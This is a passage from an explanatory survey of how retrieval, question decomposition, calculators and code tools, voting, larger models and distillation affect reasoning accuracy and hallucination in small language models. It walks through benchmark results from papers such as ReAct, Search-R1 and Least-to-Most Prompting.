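Format failures could also explain part of the loss. When a chain did not end with "answer is", the software scored the entire chain as the answer. A 20-word chain that contains the correct two-word answer would get an F1 of only about 18, because most of its words are not in the reference answer. The comparison gives only F1 scores, so it does not show how often this happened.

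Because of these results, the researchers used the 11B model's chain to search but not to answer. Taking the answer from the chain written during the search also lowered the model's score, from 66.5 to 60.9 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Errors in the chain do less harm to a search than to an answer, because a search for a sentence with a wrong date can still retrieve the right page. The final prompt also leaves out the chain, so the model doesn't have to build on the mistake.

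Even a false statement can be a useful query. In *Can Hallucinations Be Useful?*, Sengupta and Wang (2026) had an instruction-tuned 7B Qwen2.5 model answer directly, list the claims behind its answer, search with those claims and then reason about the results. In one example, the model wrongly said a football player had played for Penn State. Searching with that claim found text about where he had played, and the model corrected its answer.

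Their results also show that a model can lose right answers when it reasons over retrieved text. Across 1,500 multi-hop questions, the 7B model's first answer was right 211 times. The later steps corrected 163 wrong answers but made 71 right ones wrong, a third of the original 211. Accuracy still rose from 14.1% to 20.2%. Some of those 71 answers may only have been reworded, because the researchers required an exact match with the reference answer.

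Repeated searching can also make a small model's answers worse. In Sengupta and Wang's tests, one-step retrieval scored 17.3%, higher than four of the five systems that searched repeatedly. BehnamGhader and colleagues found that a method of repeated searching improved GPT-3.5 but lowered the F1 of Flan-T5 11B, the same model that gained from IRCoT. Their method required the model to split the question into smaller queries, whereas IRCoT only required it to write a plausible next sentence. Flan-T5 split questions poorly, and its answers tended to include everything it had retrieved.

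### Fewer hallucinations, more errors of other kinds

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the model more control over its searches. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as searching for a Wikipedia page or looking up a phrase on it. The software returns the result, and the model writes its next thought. Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to do this.

The main tests used PaLM 540B. On HotpotQA, ReAct's answer exactly matched the correct one 27.4% of the time, compared with 29.4% for CoT prompting and 28.7% for direct prompting. On FEVER, which asks whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim, ReAct scored 60.9%, CoT prompting 56.3% and direct prompting 57.1%.

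The researchers then sorted by hand 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. The table gives the results for the wrong answers.

| Reason for the wrong answer | CoT (%) | ReAct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 56 | 0 |
| Reasoning error | 16 | 47 |
| Search found nothing useful | not applicable | 23 |
| Right answer that did not match the reference wording | 28 | 29 |

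Hallucination was the main cause of the CoT failures but caused none of the sampled ReAct failures. ReAct failed through reasoning errors and unsuccessful searches instead, so accuracy hardly changed. In one common ReAct failure, the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Among correct answers, 14% of the CoT chains contained a hallucination, compared with 6% of the ReAct chains.

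The 56% figure contrasts sharply with the 2022 samples of wrong answers to math problems, where factual mistakes were rare. Yao and colleagues used a somewhat broader category, which included hallucinated reasoning as well as invented facts. Still, the contrast suggests that the kind of question strongly affects whether a chain contains hallucinations, even in a model far above the supposed 100B threshold.

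To combine the two methods, the researchers had the model switch to CoT prompting when ReAct failed to produce an answer within seven steps, sampling 21 chains and taking the most common answer. This raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1%, slightly above the 33.4% from sampling chains without any searches.

Smaller models could not learn ReAct from the prompt alone. With PaLM 8B and 62B, ReAct was the worst of the four prompting methods tested on HotpotQA. After Yao and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 3,000 successful ReAct examples, ReAct became the best. The fine-tuned 8B model beat every prompting method with the 62B model, and the fine-tuned 62B model beat every prompting method with the 540B model. Fine-tuning on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well. Yao and colleagues argue that models trained that way learn to memorize facts, some possibly false, while models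 trained on ReAct examples learn how to look facts up.

### When a missing fact is not the problem

Retrieval can do little for a model that already knows the fact but mishandles the question. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested for this failure in *OnionEval*, using short stories. In one, a book states that tulips are generally black, but a reader named Mike thinks they are generally purple, and the model has to decide whether Mike is right. Given a false statement by itself, Llama 3.2 3B judged it correctly 90.7% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 98.5%. With the story added, both scored below 1% in the main results.

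CoT prompting raised the scores on these stories to 74.9% for the 3B model and 69.5% for the 8B model. Retrieving the original facts from Google's Knowledge Graph gave scores of only 5.4% and 7.0%. Sun and colleagues conclude that these models had the knowledge but lacked guidance in reasoning.

The size of the CoT gain is uncertain. *OnionEval* reports different starting scores in its text and its main table. For the 3B model, for example, the text gives 23.9% and the table gives 0.9%. Scores near zero are far below chance, which may again mean that the software often found no answer. A model that always said no would also score zero, because Mike holds the true view in the paper's story template. The original prompt also told the models to think step by step but to reply only "yes" or "no", within a limit of 32 tokens. Some of the gain may therefore come from clearer instructions or more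 room to write. Still, the study shows that a small model's main difficulty can remain after correct facts are added to the prompt.

### Rewarding a model for useful searches

Researchers have recently trained small models to search, as Yao and colleagues did with PaLM, instead of relying on a prompt. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning with 3B and 7B Qwen2.5 models. During training, a model could reason, write a search query, read three Wikipedia passages and continue until it answered. It received a reward only if its final answer exactly matched the reference.

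The training excluded the retrieved passages from the text the model learned to produce, so it did not learn to imitate them. For one version of the 7B model, this raised average accuracy from 34.3% to 43.1%.

The next table gives the instruction-tuned models' average exact-match accuracy on seven sets of factual questions, four of them multi-hop.

| Method | 3B (%) | 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 13.4 | 18.1 |
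| CoT prompting | 1.5 | 10.6 |
| One-step retrieval | 27.0 | 30.4 |
| IRCoT | 18.1 | 23.9 |
| Trained to reason without search | 22.4 | 27.1 |
| Trained to reason and search | 32.5 | 38.5 |

CoT prompting appears to hurt accuracy badly here, especially for the 3B model, whose TriviaQA score fell from 28.8% to 3.2%. But Zhang, Bjerva and Biswas found small average gains from CoT prompting for the same two models. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct answer with extra words around it, so the drop may be mostly due to formatting. The researchers did not separate format failures from false answers.

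Training largely removes that difficulty, because a model earns no reward until it gives its answer in the expected form. When trained on the same questions without search, the 3B and 7B models both scored 9.0 points above direct prompting. Training with search added another 10.1 points for the 3B model and 11.4 for the 7B model. It is unclear how much of the first gain came from better reasoning and how much from better formatting.

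One-step retrieval is a stronger baseline. Training with search beat it by 5.5 points at 3B and 8.1 at 7B, and Jin and colleagues conclude that larger models learn to search better. Two sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but the 3B base model's score on MuSiQue, one of the hardest multi-hop sets, also suggests a limit. After the same training, the model scored 4.9%, compared with 4.7% for one-step retrieval, while the 7B base model reached 19.6%.

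IRCoT did worse than one-step retrieval with both models, the opposite of the 2022 result with Flan-T5. The models, retriever and scoring all differed, so the cause of the discrepancy is hard to identify. A developer with an untrained small model should probably try one-step retrieval first.

### Teaching a model not to rely on memory

A small model with access to a search tool may not use it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Search, Do not Guess* that Qwen3 1.7B searched less often than Qwen3 32B, even though it had less stored knowledge. In one example, when asked for the birth country of the director of *The Great Silence*, the smaller model wrote that it needed to search, but then named the wrong director from memory without searching.

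The researchers first distilled the 32B model's successful searches into the 1.7B model. This helped only a little, perhaps because the larger model often relied on facts that the smaller one did not have. They then prompted the 32B model to search for every fact and kept only examples in which it did, removing any with phrases such as "I remember". The table compares F1 scores on HotpotQA and on BrowseComp-Plus, a harder search benchmark.

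| Model | Training for search | Searches per question | HotpotQA | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 1.72 | 42.3 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Ordinary distillation | 1.89 | 47.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Always search | 2.47 | 57.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 2.84 | 58.2 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 3.02 | 60.3 | 21.0 |

Training the 1.7B model to search every time brought it almost level with the 8B model on HotpotQA, which supplied its training questions. The same training raised a 0.6B model's score from 19.4 to 47.0. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, the 1.7B model did no better with this training than with ordinary distillation, and both versions scored less than half as high as the 32B model.

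To see why ordinary distillation fell short, Liu and colleagues examined 66 questions that the 32B model answered correctly and the distilled 1.7B model did not. Hallucination contributed to 33 of the failures, poor or insufficient retrieval to 23, and reasoning errors to 13. Some failures had more than one cause, including 16 that involved both hallucination and too little searching. The researchers counted rejecting correct search results as hallucination, so not all 33 cases involved an invented fact. Even so, this is some of the most direct evidence that models under 10B answer factual questions incorrectly because they rely on false information from memory while reasoning.

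Liu and colleagues simulated letting models skip a search when they are confident of the answer, by having them answer their most confident 5% of queries from memory. The 32B model lost 0.3 points on HotpotQA, while the 1.7B model trained to always search lost 4.8. When the models answered 10% of queries from memory, the losses were 0.6 and 15.0 points. A wrong answer to an early query can misdirect every later search, just as other false statements in a chain can mislead the steps after them.

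A model that always searches depends on its sources, but the trained models coped fairly well with bad results. When the researchers made 10% of searches fail, the untrained 1.7B model's score dropped by 12.1 points, while the two versions trained to always search lost 2.3 and 1.7. Qwen3 32B, a much larger model, summarized the retrieved documents before the small model read them, so the scores do not show how well a 1.7B model would do if it read the documents itself.

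Search also doesn't solve the problem of questions that have no valid answer. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested search agents on multi-hop questions that they should decline. In most failures, the agent hallucinated an answer or searched until it ran out of attempts. Many agents kept searching after they had found decisive evidence. A model trained only on answerable questions, such as those in HotpotQA, gets no practice in stopping without an answer.

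## Splitting the question and using outside tools

IRCoT and ReAct split a question into several searches, but a question can also be split without a search engine. In an ordinary chain of thought, the model chooses the steps and carries them out in one continuous text. With decomposition, the model or a person writes sub-questions, and the model answers them one by one, often in new prompts that contain only what each step needs. A developer can then check an answer before the next step uses it, or hand a sub-question to a calculator, a search engine or another model.

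### Joining two known facts

A model can know two facts and still fail to combine them. In 2022 Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap and proposed a prompting method, self-ask, to narrow it. Suppose the question is "In what year was the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* born?" Worked examples in the prompt show the model how to proceed:

1. The model writes that it needs a follow-up question, and asks who wrote the book.
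2. It answers that John Boyne did.
3. It asks when John Boyne was born, and answers 1971.
4. It gives 1971 as the final answer.

Self-ask is close to an ordinary chain of thought, since all of this can appear in a single reply. But the model writes each sub-question in full after a fixed label, so software can pause the model after a sub-question and insert a search result in place of the model's own answer.

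Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap in newer models. Among questions whose two parts a model could answer separately, they counted the share it got wrong when it had to combine the parts without writing any steps. The gap fell from 72% for the 1B Llama 3 model to 39% for the 405B one, and from 74% for the 1B OLMo 2 model to 49% for the 32B one. It did not shrink between Llama's 70B and 405B models. Reasoning models did better, with a gap of 18% for o4-mini and 49% for GPT-4o, though those two models may also differ in ways other than their use of a chain of thought.

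*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found the same problem in three models with 1B to 1.7B parameters. Each answered at least 39 of 40 single-fact questions correctly, but only 11 or 12 of the 20 questions that combined those facts. A typical mistake was to stop halfway and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

Studies of models' internal activity suggest a reason. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a model's lower layers find the intermediate answer and its upper layers use it to look up the second fact. The process tends to fail at this second look-up. If the model writes down the intermediate answer, "Denmark", it can start the second look-up from its lowest layer.

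Press and colleagues measured the gap in GPT-3 models, so their work does not show whether a current model under 10B can write good follow-up questions. Small models also struggle with longer questions even when they write out their steps. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) reports that an 8B Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reasoned fully correctly on 53% of questions that needed two facts, 16% of those that needed three and 9% of those that needed four. Given 53% on two steps, the step-accuracy formula predicts 39% on three and 28% on four, so independent errors don't fully explain the decline. On the longest questions, several models often continued past the necessary steps and added irrelevant information.

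### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, prompted the model in two stages. The model first breaks the question into easier sub-problems. It then solves them in order, and each new prompt includes the earlier sub-problems and their answers.

In one test, the model had to join the last letters of a list of words after seeing worked examples with only two and three words. Ordinary CoT prompting was 84.2% accurate with four words and 31.8% with twelve, while least-to-most prompting was 94.0% and 74.0% accurate. On average, each extra word reduced accuracy by about 11% of its previous value with CoT prompting and about 3% with least-to-most prompting. Most of the remaining errors came from dropping or repeating a letter when joining it to the earlier ones.

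The largest gains came on SCAN, where a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into a list of actions. On commands with longer action sequences, least-to-most prompting raised accuracy from 16.2% to 99.7% for the best model and from 0% to 60.7% for the weakest.

On GSM8K, the method raised overall accuracy only slightly, from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose from 39.1% to 45.2% on problems with at least five steps but fell from 76.7% to 74.5% on those with two. When Zhou and colleagues split the failed problems by hand, the model could solve almost all of them, so the main difficulty was finding the right sub-problems. A prompt that teaches a model to split math problems doesn't teach it to split questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop.

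All of these results come from OpenAI's "davinci" models, its largest at the time, so they do not show whether a small model can do either stage.

### A separate prompt for each sub-task

*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) went further and gave each type of sub-task its own prompt and worked examples. One prompt, the decomposer, produces the next sub-question and specifies which prompt or program should answer it. Ordinary software passes the sub-question on and returns the answer, and the process repeats.

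For example, to join the fourth letters of "Herbert Alexander Simon", the decomposer delegates three sub-tasks in order: splitting the name into words, finding the fourth letter of each, and joining "b", "x" and "o" with spaces. GPT-3 was poor at finding a letter by its position, so the researchers split that sub-task into two prompts, one that numbers the letters of a word and one that picks the letter with the right number.

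Khot and colleagues also wrote the same detailed procedure into the worked examples for an ordinary chain. This single chain was less accurate than the separate prompts, so more detailed instructions cannot account for all of the gain. It contained the same kinds of mistakes, such as picking the wrong letter, but more of them. Besides being short, separate prompts have the advantage that each has room for more examples of its own sub-task.

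In tests on multi-hop questions, Flan-T5 models with 0.7B, 3B and 11B parameters answered from retrieved paragraphs. Searching with sub-questions generally gave better answers than searching once with the whole question, though on HotpotQA the benefit appeared mostly in the smaller models. The 11B model scored comparably to systems that used only Codex.

However, a GPT-3-sized model, not the Flan-T5 models, wrote the sub-questions, because only models of that size reliably produced the required format. In a separate test on long passages, Khot and colleagues tried the GPT-3 model that Wei and colleagues presumed to have 6.7B parameters. Its accuracy was close to zero with both decomposed and CoT prompting.

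The usual scoring software looks for a number after the words "answer is", so it misses answers phrased differently, such as a statement that a month's supply of gum comes to 8 packs. One simple change addressed these format failures by using a second GPT-3 prompt to extract the answer from the chain. This raised accuracy from 78% to 95% on MultiArith and from 36% to 50.6% on GSM8K without changing the reasoning.

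### Small models with a ready-made plan

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested small models on questions that had already been split for them. They prepared sub-questions for 1,433 multi-hop questions from six benchmarks and checked every set by hand. The models had no access to documents. In one condition, a model received all the sub-questions in one prompt. In the other, it answered each sub-question in a separate prompt, without seeing the original question.

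The table gives unweighted averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Direct (%) | All sub-questions together (points) | One at a time (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | +10.1 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.9 | +9.9 | +7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9 | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.3 | +11.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2 | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32.1 | +11.0 | +12.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | −3.0 | −3.3 |
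| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

The 7B and 8B models gained about as much as models with 70B or more parameters, so there is no sign of a minimum size for following a good plan. The benefit disappeared only in the three strongest models, which probably split the questions well enough on their own.

Answering the sub-questions in separate prompts helped Llama 8B more than answering them in a single prompt, but it helped Mistral 7B only about half as much as the single prompt did. A model that sees only one sub-question lacks the context of the rest of the question, which could matter if a name is ambiguous.

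Splitting the question also does not explain all of these gains. The prompt with all the sub-questions included worked examples, but the direct prompt did not, and Madhwal and colleagues did not test an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. Any prompt that made the models write out their steps might have produced some of the improvement.

*On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) offers some support for using separate prompts. The researchers chose tasks that a model had solved in three out of three attempts, then put several of them in one prompt. Accuracy fell on every dataset except two that required little reasoning, and it fell most for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Running out of space explained little of the drop. The way the tasks were selected could explain some of it, because a model that solves a task only 80% of the time has about an even chance of solving it three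 times in a row.

### When a small model writes the plan

Madhwal and colleagues note that weaker models often write poor sub-questions. In *Select-Then-Decompose*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested planning and solving separately on competition math problems, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B, 7B and 14B parameters in all nine pairings of planner and solver. Using a larger model to solve the sub-problems improved accuracy much more than using a larger model to plan.

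But a plan is useful only if software can read it. In another test, the 1.5B and 7B models specialized in mathematics struggled to write plans in the required format. Models of the same sizes distilled from DeepSeek-R1 produced far fewer invalid plans, so these failures did not depend on size alone. At 14B, however, the distilled model wrote more invalid plans than the ordinary one.

Splitting a question can also use many more tokens for little improvement. With GPT-4o-mini, a method that planned first and then solved each part scored 52.1% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 50.1% for CoT prompting. On GSM8K it scored lower than CoT prompting, at 92.5% compared with 93.5%. On a creative writing task, it used ten times as many tokens as the most token-heavy single-call method.

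Ordinary software can sometimes do the splitting instead. In *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026), a 0.5B model wrote commands for an editing program. When it wrote whole commands, 51 of 88 outputs contained no readable operation. The researchers then had the program determine what to change and which operation to use, while the model answered only small questions. Without further training, the model's accuracy rose from 5% to 91% at selecting what to change and from 0% to 85% on tasks with several operations.

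After the change, no outputs were unreadable, although 13 were still wrong. A complete run made 41 calls, up from 31, but its time fell from 92.3 seconds to 11.3 because the average reply shrank from 1,385 tokens to 26. Most of the original failures were therefore format failures that a larger store of facts would not have prevented. This approach works when a programmer knows the steps in advance, which is seldom true of an arbitrary question from a user.

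### Recomputing the arithmetic

A calculator is the simplest outside tool for a chain of thought. In 2022, Wei and colleagues took chains that models had already written and used Python to recompute every equation. If a later equation reused a result they had corrected, they carried the correction forward by matching the text. The models wrote nothing new, so any improvement came from correcting the arithmetic.

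The table gives accuracy with CoT prompting before and after this correction. SVAMP is a set of short word problems with varied structures.

| Model | SVAMP (%) | MAWPS (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 20B | 12.5 → 28.3 | 19.1 → 42.7 | 4.4 → 6.9 |
| LaMDA 137B | 37.5 → 42.1 | 57.9 → 69.3 | 14.3 → 17.8 |
| GPT-3 175B | 68.9 → 70.3 | 87.1 → 87.5 | 46.9 → 49.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 79.0 → 79.8 | 93.3 → 93.5 | 56.9 → 58.6 |

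With a calculator, the 20B model UL2 more than doubled its chain-of-thought (CoT) scores on SVAMP and MAWPS, while PaLM 540B gained less than a point on each. UL2 had evidently set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated. Its direct scores were 10.1% on SVAMP and 16.6% on MAWPS, so the calculator raised its CoT gain from 2.4 to 18.2 points on SVAMP and from 2.5 to 26.1 on MAWPS. A model far below 100B parameters could therefore benefit greatly from writing out its steps, provided that an outside tool did the arithmetic.

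Still, the correction fixed only about 18% of UL2's wrong answers on SVAMP, 29% on MAWPS, and less than 3% on GSM8K, where problems are longer. Most of the wrong GSM8K chains must have had other faults, such as a misread question or a missing step. The correction made no difference on AQuA, where the answer is a letter, and it slightly lowered three of the larger models' scores on ASDiv, another set of word problems. The smallest model in this test had 20B parameters, so the results may not apply to models under 10B.

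Newer models can write and run programs, which lets them do much more than check arithmetic. *MathConstraint* (2026) tested this on 329 problems that involve searching through many combinations. Access to Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 18.5% to 70.5% and GPT-5.5's from 66.9% to 80.9%. Large models can still gain from a tool when a task requires more computation than they can do in text.

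Access to a tool does not guarantee a better score. On engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), GPT-5.4 mini made fewer arithmetic errors in its correct answers when it could run Python, but its scores changed by no more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model chose when to use the tool, so requiring it to do so might have had a larger effect.

A small model also has to write valid instructions for the tool, and some researchers train it to do so. Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025), in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, replaced free-form reasoning with a series of short commands to a tool, and showed the model the tool's new state after each command. With this format, models of up to 3B parameters learned to use extra computation well when repairing faulty Python code. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) trained models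 from 1.5B to 32B parameters to combine reasoning with a code interpreter. The 1.5B model then used about 50% fewer tokens than when it reasoned only in words.

### Voting and verification

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, checks an answer without an outside tool by sampling several chains and taking the most common final answer. It works if the right answer is also the model's most likely one. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a yes/no question correctly on each independent attempt, a vote of five attempts will be right 68% of the time. If the chance is only 40%, voting lowers accuracy to 32%. When there are many possible answers, a right answer with a 40% chance can still win, because the wrong answers may split the vote.

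In tests by Tan and colleagues, voting over direct answers helped the 0.8B model more than it helped the 2B and 4B models. Large models can also gain, as PaLM 540B did on HotpotQA in the ReAct experiments.

Voting is less useful for detecting invented facts, because a model can repeat the same false answer. Madhwal and colleagues treated disagreement among sampled direct answers as a warning of error. The warnings were usually right, but the method missed most errors and used 6.5 times as many tokens as a single direct answer.

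In chain-of-verification, a method by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers them and revises the draft. Asking about a claim separately can help if the model has learned the fact but got it wrong in context, as when GPT-4 gave 13 as a factor of 9677 and later rejected the claim. But if the fact is missing from the model's parameters, its answer to the checking question is likely to be another guess. A weak model may also write poor checking questions, for the same reasons it writes poor sub-questions.

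Madhwal and colleagues asked each model whether it was sure of its answer, a simpler check than chain-of-verification, which they did not test. They scored this check by AUROC, where 50% is no better than chance. The average over the six benchmarks was 68% for Qwen3 8B, 65% for Llama 70B and 67% for GPT-5.1. The larger models were no better at judging their own answers, although they had fewer wrong answers to catch.

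Comparing a direct answer with the answer from the ready-made sub-questions worked somewhat better, averaging 75% for Qwen3 8B and 79% for Llama 70B. A system could use this comparison to answer "I don't know" whenever the two answers conflict. For the 8B model, this rule would withhold many correct answers on hard questions. On MuSiQue, when the model answered all the sub-questions together, more than 60% of its correct direct answers conflicted with the decomposed answer and would have been withheld.

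## Using a larger model or retraining the small one

Search engines, calculators and ready-made plans help a small model without changing it. A developer can instead switch to a larger model or train the small one further.

### What a larger model adds

Two studies cover the same five Qwen3 models, so sizes can be compared within one family. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* gives the models' accuracy, and Jung and Gonen measured how often the models gave false answers about invented things. The table shows accuracy with thinking on, and its last column averages Jung and Gonen's results across all their question types.

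| Model | TriviaQA, right (%) | GSM8K, right (%) | False answers about invented things (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 31.6 | 89.1 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 46.1 | 94.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 56.4 | 95.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.8 | 96.1 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.1 | 96.3 | 18.3 |

The 32B model answered twice as many trivia questions correctly as the 1.7B model. On GSM8K, wrong answers fell from about 11 in 100 to 4. If a typical problem takes four steps, the step-accuracy formula gives 97.2% accuracy per step for the 1.7B model and 99.1% for the 32B model. Xin's box-swapping test showed a much wider range within the same family. In the 2022 tests, scaling PaLM from 62B to 540B also fixed many of the errors caused by missing steps.

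Hallucination followed a different pattern, with false answers rising again at 32B. When Jung and Gonen asked whether an invented technical term existed, the 32B model was wrong 3.8% of the time and the 1.7B model 16.8%. But when they asked where an invented event or other named thing was located, the 32B model gave false answers 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.2% for the 1.7B model. They treated Qwen3 as a non-reasoning model, so thinking was presumably off and these results show the effect of size alone.

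The Qwen3 accuracy figures also show that a chain of thought can make up for a model's smaller size when the question supplies the facts, but much less when the model has to recall them. On GSM8K, whose questions supply the facts, the 4B model with thinking scored 94.3%, above even the 32B model without it, at 92.4%. On TriviaQA, which tests recall, a larger model was the better choice, as the 8B model scored 52.2% without thinking and the 4B model scored 46.1% with it.

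Yang, Gao and Wu (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, where 15 models answered MMLU exam questions both directly and with a chain of thought. The table gives some of their results. As before, the last two columns are percentages of each model's right and wrong direct answers.

| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | Right answers lost (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) |
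|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | 32.8 | 29.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 11.4 | 36.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 6.8 | 33.9 |
| Llama 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 52.6 | 29.4 |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 17.3 | 40.0 |
| Llama 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 7.2 | 38.1 |

From Qwen 1.5B to 32B, direct accuracy rose by 25.6 points, while the gain from CoT improved by only about 5.5 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that size adds more knowledge than reasoning ability, and that larger models reason better mainly because they turn fewer right answers into wrong ones.

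Guessing could explain much of that second finding. If Llama 1B could reliably answer 13.5% of the questions and picked at random from four options on the rest, it would score 35.1%, and about 62% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. If it picked at random again after writing a chain of thought, it would lose three quarters of those lucky guesses, or 46% of all its right answers, which is close to the 52.6% it actually lost. The same calculation gives a loss of 6% for Llama 70B, which actually lost 7.2%. It gives a loss of only 21% for Qwen 1.5B, so guessing cannot account for all of that model's losses.

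The effect of CoT prompting on Qwen 1.5B also depended heavily on the subject. It raised the model's score by 22.3 points in mathematics and lowered it by 9.0 in history and 12.4 in political science. For Qwen 32B, the corresponding changes were +13.9, −2.0 and +0.5. CoT prompting may therefore hurt a small model most on questions that depend on recall, though Yang and colleagues measured only accuracy and did not check the reasoning chains for invented facts.

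*Refusing the Impossible* (2026) measured hallucination directly, using programming requests that a model should refuse. Some were for things that are impossible in theory, and others mentioned plausible software packages that don't exist. On the impossible requests, the hallucination rate fell from 84% for the smallest models to 32% for the largest, but on the requests with nonexistent packages it fell only from 88% to 61%. When those packages were for JavaScript and Rust, the largest models still hallucinated in 85% of cases. This is a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a package name that models tend to invent.

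The two GPT-OSS models, with 20B and 120B parameters, share a training recipe, so comparing them best isolates the effect of size. The larger one hallucinated on 26% of the impossible requests and the smaller one on 30%. On plausible inventions, their rates were almost equal, at 80% and 79%. Only the 428B MiniMax-M3 did much better than the others there, at 31%. Since other large models did not, its training may matter more than its size.

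### The cost of size, and sizes that nobody publishes

The computation a model does for each token and the memory it needs to hold its parameters both grow roughly in proportion to its parameter count. Qwen3 32B needs about 19 times as much of each as the 1.7B version. Mixture-of-experts models need less computation than other models of the same size because they use only some of their parameters for each token. One Qwen3 model has to hold 235B parameters in memory but uses only 22B of them at a time.

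Outsiders cannot test the effect of size in many commercial models because the developers don't disclose it. Jung and Gonen tested four Gemini models of unknown size. Averaged over all their questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave false answers 26.6% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.2%. The rate was lower for Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 16.2%, but rose to 21.4% for the newer 3.6 Flash. Differences in size, training data or how readily the models decline to answer could each have caused these results.

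### Early distillation

Soon after the threshold claim appeared, researchers began trying to give small models the benefits of a chain. In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) used PaLM 540B and GPT-3 175B as teachers. Each teacher saw a question and its correct answer, then wrote a chain. Seeing the answer first raised the share of PaLM's chains that ended correctly from 60% to 79%. The researchers discarded the chains that ended incorrectly and trained T5 models of up to 11B parameters to write the rest.

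On GSM8K, the 11B student scored 8.1% after training on answers alone, 18.4% after training on GPT-3's chains of thought and 22.0% after training on PaLM's. Adding a calculator raised the last score to 38.2%, so the student was still making many arithmetic mistakes. A 220M student trained on chains of thought matched the 11B student trained on answers alone.

The results were worse on StrategyQA, which requires facts about the world. The 11B student scored 68.1% after training on answers alone, 67.2% with PaLM's chains of thought and 63.8% with GPT-3's. The test contained only about 207 questions, so the drops amount to two and nine questions. The paper's text reports a gain to 72.0%, but its table attributes that score to reasoning steps supplied with the dataset. Magister and colleagues suggest that a small model lacks the facts these questions need, and learning to write reasoning steps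 would not provide them.

Ho and colleagues also tried distillation in 2022, training student models on several different chains of thought for the same question. Their 6B student scored 6.8% on GSM8K and 33.3% on MultiArith, according to *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023).

Fu and colleagues used Codex, which they list as having at least 175B parameters, to generate 40 solutions to each GSM8K training question. They kept the solutions with correct answers, about 130,000 in total, and trained Flan-T5 models on them. They then tested how this training affected the models' other abilities using BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic tasks.

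| Student | GSM8K, CoT (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, direct (%) | BIG-Bench Hard, CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 250M | 3.0 → 13.4 | 24.2 → 3.1 | 25.9 → 0.1 |
| Flan-T5 760M | 6.9 → 20.2 | 30.3 → 6.5 | 30.9 → 0.3 |
| Flan-T5 3B | 13.5 → 22.4 | 39.9 → 3.2 | 35.8 → 0.0 |
| Flan-T5 11B | 16.1 → 27.1 | 47.4 → 19.6 | 41.8 → 0.0 |

All four students improved at mathematics, including the one with 250M parameters, but their scores on other tasks collapsed. Fu and colleagues describe this as trading general ability for one skill. But scores of almost exactly zero are more likely to come from format failures, as in the 2022 tests. The students may have learned to end every reply like the solution to a math problem.

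These studies measured accuracy. Neither Magister and colleagues nor Fu and colleagues counted false statements in the students' chains.

### Long chains or short answers

The early studies could not show whether student models learned from the reasoning itself or from a better teacher. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Reasoning Matter?*, separated these effects. They had one teacher, the 235B Qwen3 model, answer the same 1.6 million questions with thinking on and with thinking off. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5B to 14B parameters on one set of answers or the other. Any difference between two students of the same size should therefore come from the long chains of thought.

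On mathematics and open-ended questions, a 3B student trained on long chains matched or came close to a 14B student trained on ordinary answers. On general multiple-choice questions, the benefit of long chains was much less consistent, and students below 1.5B did about as well when trained on ordinary answers. A judge model graded the replies, so untidy formatting probably affected the scores less than in the early studies.

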